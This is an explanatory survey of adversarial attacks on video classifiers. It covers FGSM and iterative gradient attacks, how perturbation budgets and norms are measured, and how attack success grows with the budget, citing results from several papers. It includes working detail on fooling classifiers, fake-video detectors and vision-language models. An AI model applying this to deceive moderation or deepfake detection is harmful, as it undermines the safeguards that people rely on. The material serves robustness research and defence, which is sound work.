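# Perturbation budgets and visibility in adversarial attacks on video classifiers

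## Video classifiers and single-step gradient attacks

A video classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a video and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "rowing" or "playing violin". Content moderation, sports analytics and medical video analysis all use them. An adversarial attack on a video classifier changes the pixel values slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label but a person would still describe the video the same way. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered video and the original, and the perturbation budget, written ε, limits its size. In most of this literature, ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, though some budgets limit the total change or the number of altered pixels instead. Pixel values in 8-bit video run from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a gray level, so a budget of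 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8 gray levels.

A larger budget usually makes an attack succeed more often but also makes the change easier to notice. The reason it succeeds more often is easiest to see in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the common attacks.

### From frames to a label

Software usually samples short runs of frames, called clips, from a video, and the classifier scores each clip separately. *SCSampler* (2019), a paper on choosing which clips to score, defines the classifier as a function that takes F color frames of height H and width W and returns a probability for each of C classes. F is usually small. *PKS^4* (2026), which adds a motion module to a transformer, uses 8 or 32 frames, each resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Most earlier video encoders used about 16 frames, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) extended training to clips of 64 frames, which cover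 16 seconds.

To get one label for the video, the software averages the clip scores and picks the class with the highest average. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) takes 10 evenly spaced clips from each video, cuts 3 overlapping square crops from each clip, and averages the 30 sets of probabilities. Many later papers use a similar procedure. *CA^2ST* (2025) uses 5 clips and 3 crops on Kinetics-400, a benchmark of roughly ten-second YouTube videos covering 400 human actions, and *OmniStream* (2026) still describes several segments and crops per video as the standard protocol.

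Averaging over a video's clips tends to improve accuracy. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018), the classifier was right on 74.0% of single 11-frame clips from UCF-101, an older benchmark with 101 actions, and on 81.0% of whole videos with averaging over all non-overlapping clips. *SCSampler* points out that averaging can do harm on long videos because many of the clips may not contain the action.

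Averaging over clips also makes the attack harder. Suppose ten clips each give the true label a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers that probability to zero in one clip. The average is still 0.81, so the classifier still predicts the true label. The attacker therefore has to disrupt a large share of the clips. Changes to frames that the sampler skips have no effect.

Three families of classifier appear often in the attack literature. 3D-convolution networks slide small filters across height, width and time together, so they pick up shapes and short movements in one operation. Two-stream networks combine the predictions of two networks, one run on the frames and the other on optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves from one frame to the next. Transformers cut the clip into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the representation of every other. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy,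 Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defenses for video, covers 30 models, from early 3D-convolution networks to current transformers.

### The loss and its gradient

The attack needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

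An attacker uses the input gradient to decide how to change the clip. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

Two-stream networks were harder to attack this way because they use optical flow, and the classical algorithms for computing it are not readily differentiable, so the gradient cannot pass through them to the frames. In 2018, Inkawhich and colleagues replaced the classical algorithm with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates optical flow, and propagated the gradient through both networks to the pixels.

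### Deriving the single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near the original input. Write x for the input, y for its true label, g for the input gradient and δ for the perturbation. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. No term in the sum depends on any other, so the attacker can maximize each alone. If gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε; if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The whole attack is therefore

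x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

followed by clipping any value that has left the 0 to 255 range.

Take three pixel values, a budget of 8 gray levels, and a classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.90.

| Pixel value | Gradient per gray level | Change | New value | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.030 | +8 | 128 | 0.240 |
| 64 | −0.010 | −8 | 56 | 0.080 |
| 200 | +0.002 | +8 | 208 | 0.016 |

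The predicted rise in loss is 0.336, from 0.105 to 0.441, which would lower the probability of the true label from 0.90 to about 0.64. The third value changes as much as the first, although the loss is fifteen times less sensitive to it. The cap applies to each value separately, so changing the third value less would not allow a larger change to the first. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 8, would change the values by +8, −2.7 and +0.5 and raise the loss by only 0.268.

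The predicted rise is also proportional to ε, so doubling the budget doubles the rise as long as the straight-line approximation holds. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, so the budget almost equals the actual size of the change. This makes FGSM convenient for studying visibility.

### Why tiny changes add up

Changing three pixels had little effect on the label, but a clip of sixteen 224 × 224 color frames holds about 2.4 million values. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that, for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the best perturbation capped at ε per input changes the output by εmn. Because ε stays fixed as n grows, a change too small to notice at any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

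Suppose, for illustration, that the average gradient entry in that clip has a size of one millionth per gray level. A change of a single gray level everywhere, in the right directions, raises the predicted loss by 2.4, enough to take the true label from a probability of 0.90 to about 0.08. A single frame with entries of the same size would give a rise of 0.15. (Real gradients need not keep their size as frames are added, since a network may spread the same evidence over more pixels, so this does not establish that videos are easier to attack than images.)

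The attack's effect comes almost entirely from the direction chosen for each change. If each value moved up or down one gray level at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. The typical net effect would grow with the square root of n rather than with n, making it about 1,500 times weaker than the aligned change for this clip. This is why camera noise of the same size is harmless to most classifiers.

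Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but that explanation has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced where a network's output changes slope along a line through the input, and found more such changes along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This doesn't invalidate FGSM, which only needs the gradient's signs to give a direction that generally increases the loss over the distance the budget allows. FGSM finds the best perturbation exactly for logistic regression, where the linear argument is sound, but for a deep network it only estimates that perturbation from a single gradient.

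### Many small steps

The guess can be wrong when the loss curves. For example, suppose that raising one pixel value by δ gray levels changes the loss by 0.06δ − 0.01δ². The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM with ε = 8 adds the full 8, which lowers the loss by 0.16. The loss peaks at 3 gray levels, where it is 0.09 higher than at the start. An attack that moved one gray level at a time and checked the slope after each step would have stopped there.

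Iterative attacks do this for all the values at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and, after each step, clip every value back to within ε of the original:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

They called this the basic iterative method. It now usually appears as I-FGSM, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. They used a step of one gray level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 at ε = 8. Each step needs a backward pass, so the attack takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM. Plinskiy and colleagues use 20 steps at 8/255 and describe both settings as standard.

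Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented FGSM as a one-step attempt to maximize the loss within the budget and PGD as the multi-step version. With a per-pixel cap, PGD's "projection" is the clipping described above. The practical difference is that they started PGD from random points within the budget, often many times. On two datasets of small images, the loss leveled off after a few steps and ended at similar values from nearly every start, which they took as evidence that any gradient attack would struggle to do much better. They also found that strong perturbations align less with the original gradient as the budget grows. A single-step attack relies on that gradient alone, so it can fall further behind a multi-step attack at large budgets.

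Attack settings need more care on video. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, ran PGD on a 3D-convolution network trained for UCF-101 and found that only a narrow range of step sizes produced the strongest attack. The best step was about 0.2(ε + 1), or 1.8 gray levels at ε = 8. Much smaller steps gave a very weak attack. Above 2ε, the step size no longer affected the loss, as expected, because a step that long moves every value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. A weak result from an iterative attack on video may therefore be due more to poor tuning than to a robust classifier.

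In the video literature, "iterative" can also mean perturbing frames one after another. Inkawhich and colleagues' *one-shot* attack, a direct version of FGSM, changes every frame at once. Their *iterative-saliency* attacks apply the FGSM step to one frame at a time, starting with the frame that has the largest average gradient, and stop as soon as the label changes. Each frame gets at most one step, so these attacks limit the number of frames changed but do not refine the perturbation within a frame as I-FGSM does.

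### What the attacker knows and wants

All the attacks described so far are white-box, meaning the attacker can use the classifier's internal parameters and gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that the white-box assumption is very strong and that researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst case.

Black-box attackers have two main methods. They can query the classifier repeatedly and use the returned scores or labels to search for a perturbation, or they can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers. Inkawhich and colleagues used the second method, applying perturbations from their FlowNet2 system to classifiers that used classical optical flow, with weaker results than on the original system. *FeatureFool* (2025) describes an attack on video classifiers that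 needs no queries. NIST calls attacks between white-box and black-box "gray-box", and the attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) arguably qualifies because the attacker targets large pretrained video models without knowing what task they will later be adapted for.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack, such as FGSM as derived above, succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular label t, so the attacker reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss for t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). Untargeted attacks often produce a label similar to the correct one. In an example from Inkawhich and colleagues, the one-shot attack changed the label from rowing to breaststroke. Kurakin and colleagues saw image classifiers confuse one breed of sled dog with another, and devised a targeted attack toward the least likely label to force more serious mistakes.

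The attack success rate counts only videos that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 videos right and the attack changes 60 of those to wrong labels, the rate is 60/80, or 75%. Accuracy after the attack is 20%. Counting all errors would give 80%, but that includes the 20 videos the classifier had already mislabeled. If a paper reports only accuracy under attack, that figure needs to be converted to a success rate before the two can be compared. Targeted attacks may use a stricter criterion, where only the attacker's chosen label counts as success.

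### Two kinds of detector

In this field, "detector" can mean an adversarial-example detector, which is software that decides whether someone has adversarially perturbed an input. It runs alongside a classifier, so an attacker who knows about it must evade both. Kinfu and Vidal mention one such method for video, which uses optical flow to check whether consecutive frames are consistent over time. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense or detector it will face. NIST warns that many defenses that looked sound against weaker attacks later failed against stronger ones.

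A fake-video detector is a video classifier with the labels "real" and "generated or manipulated by AI", so everything above about losses, gradients and budgets applies to it, and attackers can target it. *CAM-VFD* (2026), for example, introduces a fake-video detector and attacks it with FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets of up to 8/255. Detecting whether someone has perturbed the pixels is a separate task. An adversarial-example detector should flag camera footage with an adversarial perturbation, even though that footage may still count as real under a fake-video detector's labels, and should pass an untouched AI-generated video.

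## What a perturbation budget limits in a video

A cap ε on the change to each pixel value does not limit how many frames change, how much of each frame changes, or how the perturbation varies from one frame to the next, so two attacks with the same ε can look quite different on screen. Other kinds of budget limit some of these properties instead.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Researchers set a budget by capping the norm of the perturbation δ, which reduces δ to a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three norms common in attacks on images. All three work for a clip if they are computed over all its frames.

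The usual ε caps the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one value in the video. A cap of 8 gray levels rules out a bright dot or a strong color cast but allows faint noise over the whole clip.

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits the total across all values, so the attacker can choose between many small changes and a few large ones. Because the changes are squared, moving one value by 8 gray levels uses as much of the budget as moving 64 values by one level each.

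The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, no matter how many of its three color values change. Under an L0 budget, an attacker can turn a black pixel white but can't add even faint noise across a whole frame.

None of these treats a frame as a unit. The L2,1 norm does. It takes the L2 norm of each frame's perturbation, δ⁽ᵗ⁾, and adds the results:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ⁽¹⁾‖₂ + ‖δ⁽²⁾‖₂ + … + ‖δ⁽ᵀ⁾‖₂

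If two frames have perturbations with L2 norms of 3 and 4, the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of 5 and an L2,1 norm of 7. If the attacker instead perturbs only one frame, with an L2 norm of 5, both norms are 5. Spreading a perturbation over more frames while keeping its L2 norm fixed therefore increases its L2,1 norm, so an attack that minimizes the L2,1 norm tends to leave many frames untouched.

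*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) used the L2,1 norm in an attack on action recognition, and also allowed changes only in a chosen set of frames. It reports sparsity as the share of frames left clean, so an attack that alters 4 frames out of 40 has a sparsity of 90%. On the paper's dataset, the attack had to alter at least 8 frames to succeed every time. *FMM-Attack* (2024) later used the same norm in an attack on language models that take video as input.

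*FMM-Attack* adds the perturbation's norm to the quantity it minimizes instead of capping it. A weight λ sets how much keeping the perturbation small matters relative to causing a wrong answer, so the size of the perturbation varies from video to video. Because λ can't be converted into ε, a comparison with a capped attack needs the sizes that the perturbations actually reached.

### Converting between pixel scales

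The value of ε also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner use a scale of 0 to 1, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) uses a classifier with inputs from −1 to 1.

| Gray levels (0 to 255) | On a 0 to 1 scale | On a −1 to 1 scale |
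|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0157 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 |

If a paper reports ε = 0.0314 without stating the pixel scale, the budget could be 8 gray levels or 4. A reader who guesses wrong may think an attack reached its success rate with half the budget it actually used. L2 norms also need to be converted to a common pixel scale, since they scale with the pixel values.

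The ε for the best-known picture in this literature is also easy to misread. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image classifier's label with an ε of 0.007, which would be 1.8 gray levels on a 0 to 1 scale. They explain that it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one gray level, after the network converts the image to real numbers, which fits a scale about two units wide.

Many classifiers also standardize their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 in the units the network receives. If each color has a different standard deviation, one budget becomes three numbers. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), on classifiers of financial images, defines ε on raw 0 to 1 pixels and converts it where needed, so readers have a single figure to compare.

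### Rounding to whole gray levels

Attacks compute in real numbers, but an 8-bit video stores integers. If an attack raises a value from 120 to 120.4, rounding to the nearest integer removes the change, while 120.6 becomes 121. One gray level is therefore the smallest change an attacker can make to any one value. The average change over a clip can be smaller, because many values may not change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one gray level, since the image format discards them.

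Rounding changes FGSM perturbations little at ordinary budgets. Adding or subtracting 8 gray levels from an integer pixel value gives another integer. A budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale is 7.65 gray levels, so rounding to the nearest integer produces a change of 8, slightly over the budget. A strict implementation would have to stop at 7.

Rounding puts attacks at risk when they look for the smallest perturbation that works, because they stop just past the point where the label changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding sometimes moves the image back to its correct label, but makes almost no difference at large distortions. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) separates "real" adversarial examples, which work as arrays of real numbers, from "integer" ones, which work as images that someone could save.

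Attackers can often undo the damage that rounding does to an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every value and, if the attack then failed, searched nearby integer images by changing one value at a time, which always restored it. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down. Even a change of one gray level can fool a classifier, since Carlini and Wagner changed an image classifier's labels by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. Still, a success rate measured before rounding may overstate how well an attack works on a saved video, especially at budgets of one or two gray levels.

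### What one ε leaves open

A 32-frame color clip at 224 × 224 has 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 4,816,896 values, and a single frame has 150,528. If no value is clipped at 0 or 255, a full FGSM step at 8 gray levels changes every value by 8 in both cases, so the L∞ norm of the perturbation is the same. The L2 norm is 8 × √150,528, or about 3,104 gray levels, for the frame and 8 × √4,816,896, or about 17,558, for the clip. The clip's L2 norm is therefore larger by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

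An L2 budget taken from work on images is therefore much tighter on video. A budget of 3,104 gray levels is enough to change every value in one frame by 8, but only by 1.4 if the attacker spreads the change over 32 frames. A budget of 17,558 is enough to change every value in the clip by 8, or every value in one frame by about 45. It also lets the attacker turn a black patch of almost 40 × 40 pixels white in a single frame. An L∞ cap of 8 rules out both the 45-level change and the white patch.

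Four quantities can vary while ε stays the same or nearly the same: the size of the change at each pixel, the number of frames changed, the share of each frame changed, and the change in the perturbation from frame to frame. The table compares four perturbations of the same clip, all with an L∞ norm of 8 gray levels. The frame-to-frame column gives the average over the clip, including the step from the last frame back to the first.

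| Perturbation | Frames changed | Share of each changed frame | Average frame-to-frame change | L2 norm | L2,1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern in every frame | 32 | 100% | 0 | 17,558 | 99,323 |
| Pattern with signs reversed at every frame | 32 | 100% | 16 | 17,558 | 99,323 |
| Pattern in one frame only | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 3,104 | 3,104 |
| Same pattern in a quarter of every frame | 32 | 25% | 0 | 8,779 | 49,661 |

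All four norms are identical for the first two rows because none of them depends on the order of the frames. But the first perturbation is a noise pattern that stays still throughout the video, while the second changes every value by 16 gray levels, twice the budget, from one frame to the next. FGSM on a whole clip usually falls between the two, since the sign of the gradient at a given position can differ from frame to frame.

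Published attacks vary each of these quantities. Kinfu and Vidal test a masked version of PGD that changes only a rectangular patch covering a chosen share of the frame, and another that changes only the frame's border. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) computes a short perturbation and repeats it to cover the whole video, all under one L∞ cap. The pattern never changes if the perturbation is one frame long, but with two frames it may alternate like the one in the second row.

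The choice of frames that the classifier receives also matters. Plinskiy and colleagues note that temporal sampling and perturbation budgets interact in ways that have no direct counterpart for images. Suppose a classifier takes every second frame and the attacker alters only those. A perturbation that is steady within the classifier's clip would then switch on and off at every frame of the video that a person watches.

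### Thickness and roughness

Pony and colleagues defined separate measures for the size of a perturbation and its change over time. They needed both for a flickering attack, which adds a single color offset to every pixel in a frame and changes the offset from frame to frame. The perturbation of a clip with T frames therefore consists of only 3T numbers, or 270 for their 90-frame clips.

*Thickness* is the average absolute value of those numbers. *Roughness* is the average absolute change in the offset from one frame to the next, again over the three colors. Pony and colleagues express both as percentages of the full pixel range, so 1% is 2.55 gray levels whether a paper's pixels run from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1.

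Perturbations that shift one color over a repeating cycle of four frames can have the same thickness but different roughness. Offsets of +4, +4, +4, +4 gray levels have a thickness of 1.6% and a roughness of zero. Offsets of +4, −4, +4, −4 have the same thickness but a roughness of 3.1%. A slow wave of 0, +4, +8, +4 also has that thickness, with a roughness of 1.6%, although its peak is twice as high. An L∞ cap of 4 would allow the harsh flicker of the alternating offsets but forbid the wave, which may be less noticeable. Pony and colleagues judged one perturbation less noticeable than another because it was smoother, even though it was more than twice as thick.

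Both measures are averages, so a single bright flash in a long clip barely affects them. To guard against such flashes, Pony and colleagues' attack also penalizes abrupt reversals while it searches for a perturbation. Both measures assume that the perturbation shifts every pixel in a frame by the same amount. The natural way to extend them to ordinary FGSM noise would be to average over all pixel positions, but that average would not reflect whether the noise falls on a plain wall or a patterned carpet.

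### One frame, all frames and a change of style

Hwang and colleagues applied I-FGSM to a single frame of a 32-frame clip. At ε = 8, their perturbation has the same L∞ norm as one that covers every frame, but it changes at most 3.1% of the values. It still fooled each of three networks on more than 90% of clips, so neither ε nor the total amount of change is a reliable measure of an attack's strength.

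It is also unclear which of the two perturbations is less conspicuous, and no norm can settle the question because it is about what people see. Hwang and colleagues argue that a single frame is hard to perceive because it stays on screen for only 33 or 40 milliseconds. They criticize the flickering attack, arguing that people notice changes over time more readily than flaws within a frame. Pony and colleagues, however, avoided sparse perturbations because they believed that an isolated change looks unnatural.

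A cap on pixel changes makes least sense for attacks that restyle the video. In *StyleFool*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) redraw a video in the colors and texture of another image, then query the classifier to refine the result. They call the perturbation "unrestricted". A modest shift in color across a scene can exceed 8 gray levels at most pixels, so a small ε would prohibit the method. They instead choose a style image whose main colors are close to the video's, penalize inconsistency between frames, and rely on a user study to show that the result passes as ordinary footage. Because this attack and one held to 8/255 work under different rules, comparing their success rates gives little indication of which is better.

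Two video frames can have a large L∞ difference without looking different, although a small L∞ difference does guarantee that they are close at every pixel. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang et al., 2019) measured 10,000 pairs of natural frames taken 66 milliseconds apart. The average L∞ difference was 213 gray levels, and only 1.6% of pairs were within 16, the study's figure for a typical adversarial budget. The difference can be this large because a sharp edge that moves by one pixel can change a value from nearly black to nearly white.

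### For and against a fixed ε

The main argument for a fixed ε is that it makes attacks easier to compare. It sets the same maximum change per pixel for every attack, and anyone can check that an attack stayed within it by subtracting the original video from the perturbed one. Plinskiy and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies of video classifiers used incompatible set-ups, and a common budget of 8/255 for white-box attacks removes one source of disagreement. They acknowledge that this is only one budget and that a larger one might change the rankings.

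Many of the values in use are conventional. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) adopts 10/255 because earlier work did. *From Pretrain to Pain* fixes 8/255 "to ensure imperceptibility", but that limit alone cannot ensure it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) is more careful. It compared its still images before and after an 8/255 attack, found the change perceptible on close inspection in a minority of them, and did not claim that the attack was invisible.

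The main argument against a fixed ε is that visibility depends on content. A thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), shows an image in which a budget of 4/255 leaves visible marks on flat areas such as sea and sky. When a model of visibility was used to steer the changes into textured areas, the largest change averaged 14.5 gray levels and was very hard to notice. Both assessments of visibility are the thesis's own and apply to still images.

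The share of the image changed also matters. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks on street scenes at the same 8/255 cap. One changed 99.3% of pixels and the other 61.3%, and the first scored 7.7 times higher on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. *VeilLens* attributes the difference in scores to the share of pixels changed. But that share differs by a factor of only 1.6, so the placement and pattern of the changes probably contributed too.

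If the budget caps the total change instead, the attacker can concentrate that change in parts of the image. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) held the average change per image fixed and moved more of it to the areas that most influenced the classifier. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, the attack's success rate rose from 24.0% to 40.8% as the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth of the image doubled to 21%. The largest single change also grew, and the images did not become more similar to the originals.

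In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack needs a fixed budget. Their attack alters a still image to hide an object in it from a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures. They ran it with a cap of 20 gray levels, a cap of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale (51 gray levels), and no cap. For identical images, SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, is 1 and LPIPS is 0.

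| Model and budget | Objects still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5, 20 gray levels | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5, 51 gray levels | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5, no cap | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP, 20 gray levels | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP, 51 gray levels | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP, no cap | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

On both models, the attack without a cap produced better-looking images than the attack with the loose cap, and on BLIP2-T5 it also hid more objects. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to texture. They argue that each kind of region in an image has its own budget, and that a single loose cap leads to visible changes in flat areas.

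The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that capping limits damage, since the tight cap gave the best image quality on both models, though it also weakened the attack. Any perturbation the capped attack found is still allowed when the cap is removed, so the difference must come partly from how the search proceeds and when it stops. The comparison didn't isolate texture, and it used similarity scores rather than human viewers. The loose cap was also more than six times the 8 gray levels common in work on video.

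An attack can keep a cap and add limits that depend on the content. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) confines its perturbation to the blue channel under an L∞ limit, then penalizes any part that exceeds a visibility budget calculated from the frame. It also limits LPIPS averaged over a run of frames. These added limits make results harder to compare, because two papers that use different models of visibility have different budgets even if they report the same ε.

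## How attack success changes with the budget

Plotting a classifier's accuracy against ε shows how much an attacker gains from each extra gray level. An attacker who has the gradients of an ordinary video classifier gets most of the gain from the first few gray levels. The budget matters more when the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model, when the classifier was trained on adversarial videos, or when software alters the video before classification.

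### An early curve, from 2018

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked their FlowNet2-based classifier at budgets from 0 to 0.035, in steps of 0.005. They measured its accuracy on 11-frame UCF-101 clips, each just under a second long.

The paper does not state the unit of ε. The most likely unit is a pixel scale of 0 to 1, on which 0.005 is about 1.3 gray levels and 0.035 is about 8.9. The paper mentions clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255, but if ε were in those units, even the largest budget would be a small fraction of a gray level and would disappear when pixel values were rounded, whereas the example frames show noise that becomes more obvious as ε rises. The gray levels below are therefore inferred.

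| ε | Gray levels (inferred) | Accuracy, one-shot | Accuracy, refreshed gradient | Frames changed, refreshed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74.01% | 74.01% | none |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 25.74% | 3.80% | 2.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 24.79% | 1.45% | 2.54 |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 23.63% | 0.78% | 2.37 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 19.97% | 0.27% | 2.21 |
| 0.025 | 6.4 | 17.83% | 0.21% | 2.15 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 15.36% | 0.10% | 2.11 |
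| 0.035 | 8.9 | 12.90% | 0.08% | 2.07 |

The one-shot attack applies FGSM to all 11 frames. The refreshed-gradient attack is a frame-by-frame version that recomputes the gradient before choosing each new frame. The last column averages over successful attacks only.

Increasing the budget sevenfold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the one-shot attack's success rate from 65% to 83%. The refreshed-gradient attack already had a 95% success rate at the smallest budget, so it could improve by at most about 5 percentage points. These rates assume that neither attack corrected clips that the classifier already had wrong.

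A table in the paper's appendix almost certainly gives these same results as fractions, truncated to two decimals. It lists the refreshed-gradient accuracy as 0.03 at ε = 0.005, which means 3.8%, and as 0.01 at ε = 0.01. These values seem to contradict the figures above because the columns next to them are in percent.

Averaging over clips did little to protect whole videos, because the one-shot attack perturbed every clip. Accuracy on whole videos fell from 80.96% to 29.44% at the smallest budget and to 15.48% at the largest.

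### Why the curve starts steeply and then flattens

Every correctly labeled clip has a smallest budget, d, at which a perturbation can change its predicted label. This d is the clip's distance from the nearest decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the predicted label changes. An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly those clips where d is at most ε, so its success curve shows how many clips lie within each distance of a boundary. The curve never falls as ε grows, and it is steepest at the distances where clips are most concentrated.

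For a linear classifier, d has a simple formula. Let m be the true label's lead in score over its nearest rival, and let gᵢ be the rate at which that lead changes with pixel value i. Moving every value by ε in the right direction cuts the lead by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, so

d = m / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

If a clip has 2.4 million values and |gᵢ| averages one millionth per gray level, the sum is 2.4. With a lead of 2.2, equivalent to a probability of 0.90 when there are only two labels, the label changes at 0.9 gray levels. With a lead of 8.8, a probability above 0.9998, it changes at 3.7, so even a very confident prediction can fail within a few gray levels.

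Inkawhich and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their steep start, suggesting that many clips may lie near the decision boundaries while most of the others lie far away. This is a conjecture, since they didn't measure the distances, and their refreshed-gradient results support only the first part. At ε = 0.005, the one-shot attack left 25.74% of clips correctly labeled and the refreshed-gradient attack left 3.80%, although both could change each pixel value by at most ε. So at least 21.9 of those 25.7 percentage points came from clips that had a boundary within reach that the single step missed.

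The flattening therefore seems to result more from FGSM than from clips that are hard to fool. Because FGSM never updates its gradient signs, a larger ε only moves the clip further along the same line. If that line hasn't crossed a decision boundary at a small ε, it may not cross one at a larger ε. A line that has crossed one can also return to the region of the correct label. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points between ε = 0.005 and 0.015, but it fell by another 10.7 points between 0.015 and 0.035, and the paper doesn't explain this second decline.

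A third version of the attack helps isolate the benefit of refreshing the gradient. It also works frame by frame but keeps using the original gradient. At ε = 0.005, accuracy under this attack was 25.25%, almost the same as under the one-shot attack. Both frame-by-frame attacks change the first frame identically, so refreshing the gradient helps only from the second frame onward.

Iterative attacks on other networks can produce an even steeper initial drop in accuracy. Kinfu and Vidal ran PGD with a tuned step size on a 3D-convolution network that classified 92.3% of UCF-101 test videos correctly. The attack reduced accuracy to 2.65% at 4 gray levels and 1.89% at 15. Nearly all of the decline happened below 4 gray levels, where they took no measurements. A study that starts at the usual 8/255 may miss the range where accuracy depends most on the budget.

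### Attacks computed on another model

The curve has a different shape for transferred perturbations. Inkawhich and colleagues tested theirs on classifiers that used TV-L1 and Farneback, two classical algorithms for optical flow. These are the one-shot attack's success rates, calculated from the accuracies they report:

| ε | FlowNet2 (white-box) | TV-L1 (black-box) | Farneback (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
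| 0.005 | 65.2% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 66.5% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.015 | 68.1% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.02 | 73.0% | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| 0.025 | 75.9% | 36.4% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 79.2% | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| 0.035 | 82.6% | 57.2% | 59.4% |

Even at seven times the budget, the transferred attack did less damage than the white-box attack did at its smallest budget. Part of the reason is that the two classifiers' gradients have opposite signs at some pixels. Suppose the perturbation has the right sign for entries that make up a share p of the target's total absolute gradient. In the linear approximation, its effect is then 2p − 1 times that of a white-box attack with the same budget. If p is 0.6, the attack is one-fifth as effective and needs five times the budget to have the same effect. If p is 0.5, the right and wrong changes cancel out.

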